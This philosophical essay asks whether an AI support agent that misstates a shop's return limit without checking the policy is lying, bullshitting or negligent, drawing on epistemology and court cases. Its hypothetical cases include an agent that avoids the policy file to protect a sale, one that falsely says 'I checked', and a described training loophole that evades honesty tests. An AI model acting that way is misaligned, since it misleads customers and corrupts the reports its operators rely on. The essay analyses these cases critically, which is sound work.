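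A developer could ask the laptop agent about returns several hundred times and count how often it opened the policy before answering. The questions would have to vary in wording, since an agent that checks when a customer asks about the "current" policy may not check when she just asks how long she has. Clark and Chalmers say only that Otto "rarely" acts without his notebook, so the count wouldn't settle every case. But an agent that opened the policy 95% of the time could reasonably be said to rely on it as Otto relies on his notebook, unlike one that opened it 5% of the time.

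## Whether asserting against unconsulted information is lying

Even an agent that opens the returns policy 95% of the time will sometimes answer without it. Suppose it does so when the customer asks about her laptop. If stored information can count as belief, the agent may have believed that the limit was 30 days while telling her it was 60. That looks like a lie, though lying may require more than saying something false while believing the contrary.

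### The conditions for lying

James Mahon's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy breaks the traditional definition of lying into four conditions:

1. The speaker makes a statement. Keeping quiet isn't enough, so there are no lies of omission.
2. She believes that the statement is false.
3. She makes it to another person.
4. She intends that person to believe that it is true.

The belief condition concerns what the speaker thinks, whatever the facts are. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner named Ibbieta tells his guards that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He thinks the man is somewhere else, but the guards find him in the cemetery. Ibbieta lied by the traditional definition, although what he said was true. *The Truth about Lying*, by Turri and Turri, reports three experiments that suggest a lie has to be false. This dispute doesn't affect the laptop case, because "60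 days" is false.

Philosophers argue most about whether lying requires an intention to deceive. Thomas Carson describes a student who cheated but tells a dean that he didn't. The student knows that the dean punishes only those who confess, and he doesn't care whether the dean believes him. Carson counts this as a lie because the student warrants his statement, meaning he guarantees its truth. Jennifer Saul similarly holds that liars must think they are in a setting where speakers give this guarantee, and she makes an exception for people who use the wrong word by mistake. Andreas Stokke holds that a liar proposes that everyone in the conversation accept something the liar believes is false.

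According to Krstic (2021), in *Lying, Tell-Tale Signs, and Intending to Deceive*, defenders of the traditional definition can reply either that people like the student do intend to deceive someone in some way, or that they aren't really lying. *Don't be deceived* gives the first reply, arguing that such barefaced lies are deceitful assertions.

The laptop agent seems to meet the requirements on either side of this dispute, if an AI agent can intend or guarantee anything. It was answering a customer who relied on it, and its job was to get her to accept the answer. The traditional definition requires only that the agent intended her to believe "60 days", not that it wished to mislead her. If its note or the policy file counted as its belief that the limit was 30 days, the agent seems to have met every condition for lying.

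An assertion may be a lie even if the agent's contrary belief was only dispositional. A man who has lied about his age for years may give the false figure without thinking of the real one, and he is still lying.

### Inga's lapse

Inga believes that the museum is on 53rd Street even when she isn't thinking about it. Suppose a tourist asks her the way. She misremembers for a moment and says "51st Street", then realizes her mistake after he has gone. She didn't lie, even though she said something false, wanted him to believe it, and had the contrary belief all along.

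If Otto told the tourist "51st Street" without opening his notebook, he would be in Inga's position, and so is an agent that answers without opening its note. Under extended belief, the note has the same status as Inga's memory, so the view gives no reason to judge the agent more harshly than Inga.

If Inga stopped believing "53rd Street" during her lapse, then the agent must also stop believing "30 days" whenever it answers without looking, so it has no contrary belief to lie about. Inga tried to remember, while the agent never tried to look, but that difference doesn't make the agent a liar. If Inga had answered in a hurry, without trying, she would have been careless with the tourist but still wouldn't have lied to him. The agent's weights yield "60 days" every time, whereas Inga's mistake lasts only a moment. That makes the agent more like someone with a settled false belief, who is even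 less plausibly a liar.

Gertler doesn't need this argument, because on a view that counts only occurrent states as mental, Inga had no belief about 53rd Street while she gave the wrong directions.

A case in *The knowledge norm of assertion* also distinguishes what a speaker has stored in memory from what he bases his assertion on. Eddie has memorized that 16 × 57 = 912, but the fact doesn't come to mind when his partner asks, so he works it out again. His correct answer is based on the new calculation. If he had miscalculated and said 902, he would have contradicted something he knew, but he wouldn't have lied.

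### What turns a contrary belief into a lie

Pepp explains in *Truth Serum, Liar Serum, and Some Problems about Saying What You Think is False* why the usual definitions of lying fail here. They require a statement and a belief that the statement is false, but they don't specify how the two must be connected. Inga has both, but they are unconnected. The missing connection might be that the speaker is aware of the contrary belief, that she uses it, or that she intends to speak against it.

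In many cases of unconscious belief, whether a speaker is lying seems to depend on what she is aware of believing. Stokke, in *Lying and Insincerity*, treats insincerity as a shallow phenomenon that depends on conscious attitudes. Chan and Kahane, in *The Trouble with Being Sincere* (2011), give counterexamples to several definitions of insincerity. In one, which Pepp retells, a British professor's hiring decisions show that deep down she thinks British degrees are the best. She is unaware of this and has concluded from the evidence that foreign degrees are just as good. To protect university funding, she tells a newspaper that British universities are the best in the world. She seems to be lying, even though her statement matches her deeper belief.

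Schwitzgebel's *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* describes the reverse. Juliet, a philosophy professor, has studied the evidence and sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent. Yet Black students never look bright to her on the first day of class, and she is more surprised when they make good comments than when other students do. Kaipeng sincerely agrees with the Stoics that death isn't bad, but he trembles on the battlefield.

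Philosophers disagree about what such people believe. Some go by what the person sincerely judges, and others by how the person reacts day to day. Others say the person shifts between two beliefs or holds both at once. Schwitzgebel thinks Juliet is in between believing and not believing in equality. Whichever view is right, she isn't lying when she defends equality in a debate, because she is saying what she has concluded is true. Even if her reactions show a contrary belief, that isn't enough to make her statement a lie, just as Inga's memory isn't enough in her case.

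Awareness of the contrary information isn't enough for lying either. Pepp imagines an anxious host who knows that his guest Isaac is a vegetarian and has cooked him a special meal. Flustered because nobody is passing Isaac the steak, he says, "Isaac might like some meat." He may even be reminding himself at that moment that Isaac doesn't eat meat, but he isn't lying. Nor is someone who thinks "53rd Street" but says "51st" by a slip of the tongue, and Saul makes an exception for linguistic mistakes to cover such cases. The man with the practiced lie about his age suggests that conscious awareness isn't even necessary. If so, we can judge whether an AI agent is lying without knowing whether it is conscious.

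A statement should count as a lie only if the speaker's contrary belief was available when she chose her words, so that it could have stopped her. Requiring that the belief caused her to say what she did would be too strict. That requirement would clear Inga, because "53rd Street" played no part in what she said, but it would also clear some liars. *Bullshitters and Ordinary Liars* (Stokke and Fallis 2025) describes a Fourth of July orator who tells the story of George Washington and the cherry tree to look patriotic, although she has researched Washington's life and firmly believes the story is false. She is lying, but her disbelief doesn't explain why she tells the story, since she would have told it for the same reason if she had believed it.

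The host's knowledge that Isaac is a vegetarian was available too, so something else must distinguish the host from the orator. The orator goes ahead knowing that the story is false, while the host is just muddled. That suggests a difference in intention, though most liars don't aim at falsehood as such. In another of Pepp's examples, someone who boasts of getting a PhD at age 10 wants to impress people and would be happier if the boast were true. He is somewhat like a marathon runner who knowingly wears out her treasured sneakers but doesn't run in order to do so.

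A definition of lying that requires the speaker to know her statement is false doesn't quite work either. Pepp describes a jewel thief who thinks her interrogators have given her a truth serum, which she believes will make her reveal where the jewels are while it seems to her that she is lying. She tries to lie anyway and names the wrong place. No one gave her a serum, so she has lied, although she thinks she probably told the truth. Pepp doesn't reach a finished definition and suspects that one will have to wait for a better account of intentional action.

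Self-deception is the hardest test of whether lying requires awareness of the contrary belief. Suppose a man believes deep down that he is going bald. The belief makes him avoid mirrors, but he won't admit it even to himself, and he tells a friend that his hair is as thick as ever. He is sincere if lying requires awareness, but he may be lying if the belief only has to influence his behavior, because it makes him so keen to deny that he is balding.

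In *How to Express Implicit Attitudes*, Unnsteinsson (2023) gives some support to the second answer by arguing that unconscious attitudes can determine whether someone speaks sincerely. In the main example, a speaker firmly believes that a friend should have a golden bathtub for her birthday, but is too embarrassed to admit this even to himself. He says, "A golden bathtub would be nice," and thinks he is only making a suggestion. Unnsteinsson thinks the speaker is expressing the hidden belief. But the argument covers only words that fit both the hidden attitude and the one the speaker would admit to. It doesn't apply to someone who believes one thing and says the opposite, so it can't show that saying "60 days" is an insincere expression of "30 days".

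The unopened file differs from the bald man's hidden belief because it doesn't influence the reply and the agent isn't avoiding it. The agent can't be aware of a figure it has never processed, use it, or decide to contradict it. The same is true of the old note and the dropped file, because their text was outside the context when the model wrote "60 days". So we can say the agent didn't lie about the return period without first deciding exactly how a liar's belief must be connected to her words.

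### Suspecting, avoiding and not caring

So far, the agent has not suspected that it might be wrong. Suppose instead that it is unsure, and gives 60 days a 40% chance of being right, 30 days a 35% chance and 14 days a 25% chance. Its best guess is 60, but it thinks 60 is probably wrong. Without opening the file, it tells the customer "60 days".

By the traditional definition this isn't a lie, since the agent doesn't believe that 60 is false. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carson also counts as lies statements that the speaker thinks are probably false, or simply doesn't believe. Seana Shiffrin holds that people who are agnostic about a claim lie if they assert it without qualification. Pepp reports that Saul would instead call this bullshitting.

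Carson's broader condition seems to count too many statements as lies. Pepp describes a witness who thinks that robbers have given her a drug that will make her lie to the police. She tries to tell the truth anyway and says there were six people in the getaway car. She thinks her statement is probably false, but she isn't lying. Unlike the agent, she is sure of what she saw and doubts only whether her words match it, but both are trying to give the right answer. The agent's flat answer is dishonest because it hides the agent's doubt, even if it isn't a lie about returns. The agent could have said, "I think it's 60 days, but I haven't checked," and the customer would have known to look at the policy herself.

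An agent might also avoid the file on purpose. Suppose the shop rewards the agent for sales, and before replying it writes in its reasoning that the policy probably gives a limit shorter than 60 days and that reading the file could lose the sale. It then says "60 days" without opening the file. Its belief about the limit clearly affects what it does, since that belief is why it didn't look. If the agent is fairly confident that the limit is shorter, it believes that "60 days" is false and lies by the traditional definition, although it has never seen the correct figure. The statement is a lie because of what the agent already believes about the limit, not because of the unread text in the file.

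If the agent has no view about the limit and prefers not to find out, it probably isn't lying, but it may still be deceiving the customer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Michael, who has no belief about whether a bridge is safe but convinces Gertrude that it is, when it is in fact dangerous. Under one definition Carson considers, Michael deceives her because he intentionally gives her a false belief that he doesn't share. *Honesty and the Truth* argues that an act is honest only if the person intends to express the truth. It's hard to see how a speaker could intend that while deliberately avoiding the one document where she could find the truth.

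Someone else may keep the agent from learning the truth. Suppose the manager knows that the limit is 30 days and removes the agent's access to the policy so that it will keep saying 60. The agent is sincere, but the manager is deceiving customers, which, unlike lying, doesn't require saying anything to them.

The last possibility is that the agent doesn't care whether its answer is true. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called speech of this kind bullshit and at first contrasted it with lying, but later accepted that a statement can be both. Stokke and Fallis suggest that speakers aren't guided by the truth if they would say the same thing, for the same reasons, whether they believed it or not. Louise, who wants to sell an umbrella, tells a man going to Chicago that it always rains there at that time of year. She believes the opposite, but she would have said it to make the sale either way,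 so she is both lying and bullshitting. Jerry gets out of a dinner invitation by inventing a dinner with his mother. He is only lying, because if he really had been seeing his mother, he would have said so because it was true.

This test is easier to run on an AI agent than on Jerry. A developer can ask about laptops many times, with "30 days" in the context in some runs and "60 days" in others. If the answer changes with the context, the agent is guided by what it has read. The small models that Varlamov and colleagues tested behaved much like this, usually switching to the tool's answer once they saw it. The careless agent would probably pass too. It says what it believes but doesn't check whether its belief is correct. Some philosophers define bullshit more broadly, as speech that is careless about the evidence, and they could call the careless agent a bullshitter.

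An agent that said "60 days" regardless of what was in its context would look more like Louise. The developer would still have to find out why, since the agent might be misreading the policy rather than trying to sell laptops. If it always says "60 days" because generous terms help sales, it is bullshitting, and it is also lying when it has read and understood the 30-day limit.

### The verdict on each laptop case

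Two of the six cases could involve a lie. In the open-file case, "30 days" was in the context, so each of the three views gives some reason to say that the agent believed it. But the agent may have been muddled, like the anxious host, and after reading the line about laptops given a figure it associated with other shops. The evidence of a lie would be stronger if the agent's reasoning mentioned the 30-day limit and then gave a motive for saying 60.

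In the false report, the agent said "I checked" when it hadn't opened the policy file. Its belief about checking doesn't depend on any store, because its context includes a record of the tool calls made during the conversation, and none of them opened the file. If the agent took account of this and said "I checked" anyway, it lied. If it added the phrase because confident answers often include it, and would have done so whether or not it had checked, the phrase is bullshit. Either way, the agent was dishonest about what it had done. If the harness had cut the record from a long conversation, however, an agent could be honestly mistaken about having checked.

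| Case | If stored information can be belief | If belief stays with the part that speaks | If belief depends on the purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| The unopened file | No lie; the agent may have believed 30 days but didn't use that belief | No lie; it believed 60 days | No lie; it believed 60 days for the purpose of a quick answer |
| The dropped file | No lie; much like Inga's lapse | No lie; it no longer believed 30 days | No lie; same as the unopened file |
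| The open file | A lie if it took in the limit and said 60 anyway; otherwise a mistake | Same | Same |
| The old note | No lie; the closest match to Inga's lapse | No lie; it would have had to learn the figure again | No lie; same as the unopened file |
| The web page | No lie; the page wasn't part of what it believed | No lie | No lie |
| The false report: "60 days" | No lie; same as the unopened file | No lie | No lie |
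| The false report: "I checked" | A lie if it took account of the record; bullshit if it didn't care | Same | Same |

The three views give the same result about lying in every row, but they differ on whether the agent contradicted itself, most clearly in the case of the old note. If the note was a belief, "60 days" conflicted with something the agent believed, so the agent would fail a standard of honesty that compared its statements with everything it believes, even though it didn't lie. If only the part that speaks holds beliefs, there was no conflict, and the agent would pass. If belief depends on the purpose, the result depends on whether the standard covers only quick answers or also how the agent handles refunds.

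They would also disagree about whether the agent's reply to the customer's complaint is true. Suppose it reads its note and tells her, "I had no idea it was 30 days." This is true if only the part that speaks has beliefs, but false if the note was one of the agent's beliefs, since it would then have believed all week that the limit was 30 days. The agent could say it sincerely either way, so again it wouldn't be lying.

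A speaker can sincerely say something they shouldn't have said. *Norms of assertion in the United States, Germany, and Japan* describes a survey about Bob, who has good reason to believe that his colleague Jill drives an American car but doesn't know that she has switched to a German one. Between 75% and 83% of respondents in each country thought that, if asked, Bob should say she drives an American car. Unlike Bob, the laptop agent had no good reason for its answer, and it could easily have checked.

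## When failing to look is negligence and when it is no fault

Evans and colleagues propose a standard for AI statements that distinguishes Bob's reasonable mistake about Jill's car from the laptop agent's avoidable one. The standard does not settle what either speaker believed.

"Truthful AI" defines a negligent falsehood as a statement that is unacceptably likely to be false, made when an AI system should have been able to recognize this. Evaluators first judge how likely the statement is to be false, using all available evidence, including facts that came to light later. They then ask whether an AI system could have seen the problem at the time. That depends on what information the agent had access to, how well current AI systems understand the subject, and how strict the standards for the subject are, but not on why the agent made the statement.

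Access here covers everything the agent could easily have reached. Saying "60 days" without opening the file is therefore a negligent falsehood, whether or not the agent believed what was in the file. The same is true in the case of the old note, if the agent could easily have found it. The case of the web page is less clear, because a sensible search might have missed it. A statement that is more than 50% likely to be true can still fail the standard if the speaker sounds much more confident than the evidence justifies.

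Evans and colleagues worry that judging AI systems only by honesty would create a loophole. If training rewards a system for saying something false and penalizes it only for contradicting its beliefs, the system may come to believe the falsehood. This loophole is easier to use when the system has to look information up. A shop that profits when its agent tells customers "60 days" could pass an honesty test by building an agent that never reads the policy.

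Evans and colleagues suggest judging what was feasible for an agent by comparing it with other AI systems built for similar purposes. If the standard were the agent's own abilities, companies could escape blame by using weak systems. Suppose an AI sales agent claims that a hat blocks almost all ultraviolet light, when it blocks only one type. The claim is negligent if almost all other AI sales agents would say something much closer to the truth or admit they didn't know.

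But if every shop's agent answered return questions from its weights, none of them would count as negligent under this comparison. Evaluators could build their own agent to compare with, at some expense. Evans and colleagues also describe a method in which evaluators and a panel of AI systems each score the statement's accuracy from 0 to 1. The statement is negligent if both scores fall below a set threshold. For the laptop agent, the result would depend largely on whether the panel had the policy file and opened it. A panel working from its weights might give "60 days" a fairly high score.

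### Evidence an agent has and evidence it should have had

Philosophers disagree about whether failing to look can make a belief unreasonable. Evidentialists hold that a person's belief is justified if and only if the evidence they have supports it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidentialism* retells an example from Richard Feldman, a leading evidentialist. A professor remembers that yesterday's newspaper listed a film at 8:00. Films usually start at the same time each day, so he believes it will start at 8:00 tonight. He has today's paper in his hand but doesn't look. He and his wife arrive to find that the film started at 7:30, as today's paper said, and she tells him he wasn't justified in believing it would start at 8:00.

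Feldman thinks she is wrong. On the drive to the theater, the professor believed exactly what his evidence supported, and whether he should have gathered more evidence is a separate question. In a passage that *Evidentialism & Normative Expectations* quotes, Earl Conee and Feldman accept that justified beliefs "can result from epistemically irresponsible actions."

This defense is weaker for the laptop agent. The professor had yesterday's listing for the same theater, while the agent had only what it had learned in training, perhaps from other shops. The agent also told a customer what it believed, and the customer relied on it. Even if Feldman is right about belief, the agent may have acted irresponsibly by speaking before it looked.

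It is also unclear what evidence the agent had. Perrine (2018) explains in *Evidentialism, Knowledge, and Evidence Possession* that Feldman counts as evidence only what a person is currently thinking of. For an agent, that would be roughly the context. Perrine objects that people would then lose most of their knowledge when they sleep. Kevin McCain's more moderate account adds whatever a person is disposed to bring to mind when considering the question. On the closest equivalent for agents, the notes on returns would be part of the careful agent's evidence but not the careless agent's, because the careless agent never retrieves them.

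Perrine's counterexample to McCain suggests that the careless agent shouldn't be excused so easily. In the example, Ray is a researcher whose own published studies support a certain conclusion, but when he thinks about it, only his prejudices come to mind. He could summarize the studies if anyone asked, so Perrine thinks they are still part of his evidence. By the same reasoning, an agent's notes are still part of its evidence even if it habitually ignores them. The unopened policy is different because the agent never stored it. To explain what was wrong with not opening it, we need an account of evidence the agent should have had but didn't.

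According to Goldberg's *Should have known*, a person who doesn't know something should have known it if other people have, or would have, legitimate expectations about what she knows that she could meet only by knowing it. These expectations can come from her role in a legitimate practice, or from moral and epistemic standards that apply to everyone. Simion (2024), in *Evidence You Should Have Had and Resistance*, illustrates this with a doctor who still believes that stress causes stomach ulcers and hasn't read the widely available research showing that bacteria cause them. Patients are entitled to expect doctors to keep up with the literature. Similarly, a customer is entitled to expect a shop's support agent to know how long she has to return a laptop.

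Goldberg also holds that the evidence someone should have had limits how justified her belief can be. Benton, in *Knowledge and Evidence You Should Have Had*, restates this in terms of probability. Suppose the agent's own evidence makes 60 days 80% likely, and reading the policy would lower this to 1%. On Goldberg's principle, the agent's belief is no better justified than it would be at 1%, even before it reads the policy. Benton finds this strange because reading the policy would then not change how justified the belief is, when surely the bad news should lower the agent's justification once it arrives.

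We can keep both figures when judging what the agent told the customer. The 80% describes what the agent had reason to think, and the 1% describes how good its answer would have looked if it had done its job. Goldberg, whom Benton quotes, cares about the lower figure because a person without the evidence she should have had exposes others to "an additional risk of falsity and unreliability."

Expectations alone don't create a duty, though. Benton imagines a professor who always returns her reviews of journal articles within a week. Editors reasonably expect the next one within a week, but she breaks no rule if it takes longer. Customers who have noticed that an agent usually checks the policy are in a similar position. They have a stronger complaint if checking is part of the agent's job, or if the shop has told them that it checks.

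Simion thinks social expectations are the wrong foundation, because a society can have bad ones. Reports of sexual assault would be no weaker as evidence in a community that routinely distrusted the people who made them. AI agents could raise a milder version of this problem. If years of bad answers taught customers to expect nothing from a shop's chat agent, the shop's duty to check would shrink as its service got worse. Goldberg counts only legitimate expectations, but that requires an account of what makes an expectation legitimate. The burden of checking and the harm from a mistake seem like better starting points than what customers are used to.

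### Whether the shop knew

Some philosophers would say that the shop knew the limit was 30 days even if its agent didn't. Alexander Bird proposes that a scientific community can know things that none of its members know. Povich's *Social Knowledge and Supervenience Revisited* describes Bird's two main cases. Dr. Q. makes a discovery but dies without publishing it, so the community never knows it. Dr. N. publishes a discovery in a reputable journal, and everyone forgets it after she dies. Bird thinks the community still knows Dr. N.'s result because other scientists can look it up.

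On Bird's account, a group that knows things must regularly produce statements, have ways of making them likely to be true, and use them in its actions or further thinking. Scientific publishing meets these conditions, and a shop with a carefully reviewed policy folder might too.

Jennifer Lackey denies that the community knows Dr. N.'s result. She compares the result to a friend's confession to a crime in an unopened letter on someone's desk. The owner of the desk is in a position to know about the crime but doesn't know yet. Lackey also argues that knowing something makes it rational to act on it, but scientists who approved a drug whose safety depended on Dr. N.'s forgotten result would be acting irrationally, and the drug would be safe only by luck.

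Povich replies that acting on knowledge is different from merely happening to act in line with it. In Lackey's example, the publication played no part in the decision. Povich imagines an automated system that checks old results for statistical quality and passes the good ones to another system, which recommends drugs for approval. If the community approved a drug this way, its decision would rest on Dr. N.'s result even though no one was aware of that result. Similarly, an agent that retrieves the returns policy before drafting a refund bases the draft on the policy, whereas the policy had no influence on the reply of "60 days".

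Lackey also objects that if a group knows whatever its members can look up, it becomes hard to say that the group should have known something but didn't. Hiller and Randall, in *Epistemic Structure in Non-Summative Social Knowledge*, discuss her example of three Chicago police officers. One knows that a boy is missing, another knows that he was wearing a Frida Kahlo T-shirt, and the third has seen a boy in such a shirt walking with a man in a park. Nobody puts these facts together, so it would be odd to say that the police department knew where the boy probably was.

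Hiller and Randall agree, and conclude that a group doesn't know something just because it could look it up. The group also needs a working structure for handling information of that kind. If the officers had to file reports in a central system that automatically combined them and printed an alert, the department would know where the boy probably was, even before anyone read the alert. If the system broke down without anyone noticing, the department wouldn't know, even though every officer's mind would be the same in both cases.

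This explains why a forgotten article can count as knowledge but a forgotten police record doesn't. Scientists created journals and indexes so that later researchers could find old results, while the police in Hiller and Randall's example consult their archive only occasionally. If the shop built its agent to read the policy folder before answering, the folder is like the journals, because it is part of how the shop handles return questions. If the shop put the folder there in case someone needed it, the folder is more like the police archive, and the agent's access to it adds little to what the shop knows.

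Hiller and Randall (2023), in *Group Dispositional Belief, Information Possession, and "Epistemic Explosion"*, add that a group must possess the information. They imagine one society that looks things up on Wikipedia online and another that has downloaded all of Wikipedia onto its computer. In their view, only the second knows Wikipedia's contents. They admit that this view is hard to defend if one defines knowledge by how it works, because the two societies may work in almost the same way. They also reject extended minds. According to them, Otto doesn't know the museum's address when he isn't looking at his notebook, but Otto and the notebook together form a one-person group that does.

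Whether Bird or Lackey is right makes little practical difference to the laptop customer. The shop either knew the limit and failed to pass it on, or was only in a position to know it and failed to find out. Either way, someone should have made sure the agent's reply reflected the policy. Courts have had to decide when this kind of failure makes an organization liable.

### How courts treat unchecked files

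The US Supreme Court considered a close human parallel to the unopened file in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). The newspaper had printed an advertisement by supporters of Martin Luther King Jr. that contained several errors about events in Montgomery, Alabama. News stories in the paper's files contradicted some of the claims, but nobody had checked them. An Alabama jury awarded $500,000 to L. B. Sullivan, the city commissioner who supervised the police.

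The Supreme Court overturned the award. It held that public officials can't recover damages for false statements about their official conduct unless the speaker knew the statement was false or showed reckless disregard for whether it was. The stories in the files didn't prove that the *Times* knew, because the knowledge had to be in the minds of the people responsible for publishing the advertisement. The failure to check was negligence at most. The Court's test for knowledge is much like the view that belief stays with the part that speaks. But the Court set a high bar to protect criticism of officials, and a shop describing its own returns policy has no similar claim to protection.

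*Derry v Peek* (1889), an English case, separates fraud from carelessness. A tramway company's prospectus stated that the company had the right to use steam power. But it needed the consent of the Board of Trade, which later refused permission for most of the line. An investor sued the directors for deceit, but the House of Lords ruled for them because they had honestly believed the statement. Lord Herschell explained that a false statement is fraudulent if the speaker knows it is false, does not believe it is true, or makes it recklessly, without caring whether it is true.

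By this test, the careless agent isn't a fraud, because it believes what it says. An agent that would say "60 days" to make a sale, whatever the policy, is much closer to one. Parliament thought the decision left investors with too little protection. The next year it made directors liable for false statements in a prospectus unless they had reasonable grounds for believing them, which in effect added a duty to check to the duty not to deceive.

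Knowledge can also be spread among several people, as in Lackey's police case. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller checks at once. The bank had to report cash withdrawals of that size but didn't. The trial judge told the jury to treat the bank's knowledge as the sum of what its employees knew, and the appeals court approved that instruction. Without such a rule, a company could avoid knowing things by dividing the work among its staff.

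On that approach, the shop knew its own returns policy because the manager who wrote it knew it. But to convict the bank, prosecutors also had to show that it broke the law willfully. The appeals court held that the jury could infer willfulness partly from the bank's flagrant indifference to its reporting duties. Other US courts have been reluctant to find fraud by adding together what different employees knew.

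In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travelers after his grandmother died. The chatbot answered that customers could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Its answer linked to a page on the airline's own website, where the airline said it didn't give this reduction after travel. The airline refused the refund, and Moffatt took the airline to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia.

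The tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because the airline had a duty to take reasonable care that its chatbot was accurate and had failed to do so. The decision did not depend on what the chatbot knew or believed. Moffatt received 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

### When a lookup is worth its cost

An agent that checked everything would never finish its work, so reasonable care must require less than that. A simple rule compares the burden of a lookup with the harm it is likely to prevent. Let *c* be the burden of the lookup, *p* the chance that the unaided answer is wrong, *q* the chance that the lookup would correct a wrong answer, and *L* the loss if a wrong answer stands.

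If the agent answers at once, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. If it looks first, a wrong answer survives only when the lookup fails to correct it, so the expected loss falls to *p* × (1 − *q*) × *L*, and the agent also pays *c*. Looking is therefore worthwhile when

*c* < *p* × *q* × *L*

Suppose that opening the returns policy costs $0.002, the agent's unaided answers about returns are wrong 8% of the time, and reading the policy would correct 90% of these mistakes. If a wrong answer could leave the customer with a $900 laptop that she can't return, the lookup prevents an expected loss of 0.08 × 0.9 × $900 = $64.80. That is more than 30,000 times its cost, so failing to look is negligent. The lookup would still be worth its cost if the agent were wrong only once in 400,000 answers.

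Now suppose someone asks whether a discontinued $50 keyboard came with a cable. The agent's answers to such questions are wrong 1% of the time. The only way to check is to pay an employee $30 to search old paper catalogs, which would correct a wrong answer 30% of the time. The search would therefore cost $30 to prevent an expected loss of 0.01 × 0.3 × $50 = $0.15. If the agent answers without the search and is wrong, it isn't at fault for failing to look.

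The idea comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge loaded with flour broke loose in New York Harbor in January 1944, drifted into a tanker and sank. The worker in charge of the barge had been ashore for 21 hours. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability *P* that the barge would break away, the seriousness *L* of the resulting injury, and the burden *B* of taking precautions. The owner would be liable if *B* was less than *P* × *L*. The harbor was crowded because of the war, so Hand thought it fair to expect the owner to keep someone aboard during working hours. The lookup rule adds *q* because a precaution helps only to the extent that it works.

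The agent can't safely use its own confidence to estimate *p*. The laptop agent had no doubt about 60 days, so by its own estimate there was nothing to correct. A better estimate would come from the shop's records of how often unchecked answers to similar questions were wrong.

The rule also assumes that looking never does harm, but a store can be wrong or out of date. If *r* is the chance that a lookup turns a right answer into a wrong one, looking is worthwhile only when

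*c* < (*p* × *q* − (1 − *p*) × *r*) × *L*

Suppose the agent is right 99% of the time without looking, 5% of the entries in an old folder are wrong, and the agent accepts whatever it finds. For every 100 answers, looking would prevent at most one mistake and cause about five. This worry is realistic because the small models that Varlamov and colleagues tested usually gave up a right answer when a tool contradicted it. The shop would do better to correct the folder before telling the agent to rely on it.

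Even with good estimates, the rule adds up everyone's costs without considering who bears them, although the shop pays for the lookup and the customer bears the loss. It is also hard to apply to losses without a clear price, such as harm to a patient's health. Finally, it doesn't account for what the listener was led to expect. If a customer has paid to have every answer checked against the current policy, an unchecked answer breaks that agreement, even when checking would have cost more than it was likely to save.

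### Who is at fault

An AI agent can't pay damages, so calling it negligent mostly means that its conduct fell short of a standard. Someone else has to answer for that, who might be the developer (the company that built the agent) or the operator (here, the shop that put it to work).

As the tribunal understood it, Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page.

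Evans and colleagues divide responsibility by the source of the failure. Developers are responsible for systems that don't reliably aim at the truth, and those who instruct a system are responsible for failures their instructions cause. If outside sources misled the system, and it had good reason to trust them, its statement probably wasn't negligent. The table applies this division to the shop.

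| What went wrong | Who is mainly at fault |
|---|---|
| The agent can open policies but rarely does, whatever its instructions | The developer, and also the shop if it never tested the agent |
| The shop told the agent to answer quickly without checking | The shop |
| The shop never gave the agent access to the returns policy | The shop |
| The shop left last year's policy in the folder | The shop |
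| Several sensible searches missed the right passage | Whoever built or chose the search tool, if a better one was feasible; otherwise nobody |
| A supplier's website, normally reliable, gave the wrong figure | Nobody at the shop or the developer |

If an owner should reasonably have given the system some information but did not, Evans and colleagues suggest holding the owner responsible as if it had deployed a system that "knowingly" made the false statement. Without such a rule, a shop could avoid responsibility by withholding information from its agent. In the third case the agent has done nothing wrong, because it had no policy to open.

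Goldberg's account fits that case well. Someone can fail to know something that others legitimately expect her to know without being to blame. The customer can fairly say that the agent should have known the limit, even if the blame lies entirely with the shop.

### Saying that an answer is unchecked

Evans and colleagues would judge "From memory, it's 60 days, but I haven't checked the policy" much less severely than a flat "60 days". They think AI systems should be free to make almost any claim, even one that contradicts a consensus, if they express enough uncertainty.

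They also point out that an agent can give a probability without sounding unsure. If it says it has considered all the evidence and is exactly 80% sure, it is still telling the customer that there is little point in looking elsewhere. If it says "I haven't checked," she may learn less about the odds, but she knows what to do next.

Whether a warning is enough depends partly on how easy it would have been to look. If half of all customers who hear the warning check the policy themselves and find the right limit, the expected loss that a lookup would prevent in the laptop example falls by half, from $64.80 to $32.40. That is still far more than the $0.002 a lookup costs. The customers who check also have to spend several minutes doing what the agent could have done for them. So an agent that can easily open the file should do so rather than rely on the warning.

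In the keyboard case, the agent probably takes enough care by giving the warning. The same is true when it has searched sensibly and found nothing, or when the policy is on a system that is temporarily down. In these cases the agent should also say what it tried, because "I searched the policy folder and found nothing on laptops" is more informative to the customer than a general statement that it might be wrong.

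Two chatbot cases suggest when warnings will protect a company. Air Canada's chatbot linked to the page with the correct rule, but the tribunal saw no reason customers should have to check one part of the airline's website against another. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a journalist gave ChatGPT a link to a lawsuit and asked for a summary. It first replied that it couldn't open the link, but then produced a summary falsely stating that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement.

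A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI. It found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position wouldn't have taken the summary as fact, because ChatGPT had given warnings about its limits and the journalist soon confirmed that the claims were false. It also found no evidence that OpenAI had been negligent. Moffatt had no such warning and spent money because of the answer. A shop's customer is much more like Moffatt, because she is asking the shop about its own rules.

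Warnings also lose their value if an agent attaches one to every answer. Evans and colleagues compare such warnings to terms of service, which almost everyone ignores. They expect developers to avoid constant caveats, which would irritate users. But a shop worried about lawsuits might accept that irritation to protect itself. A warning is useful only if the agent omits it from answers it has checked, so that customers can tell which answers are unchecked.

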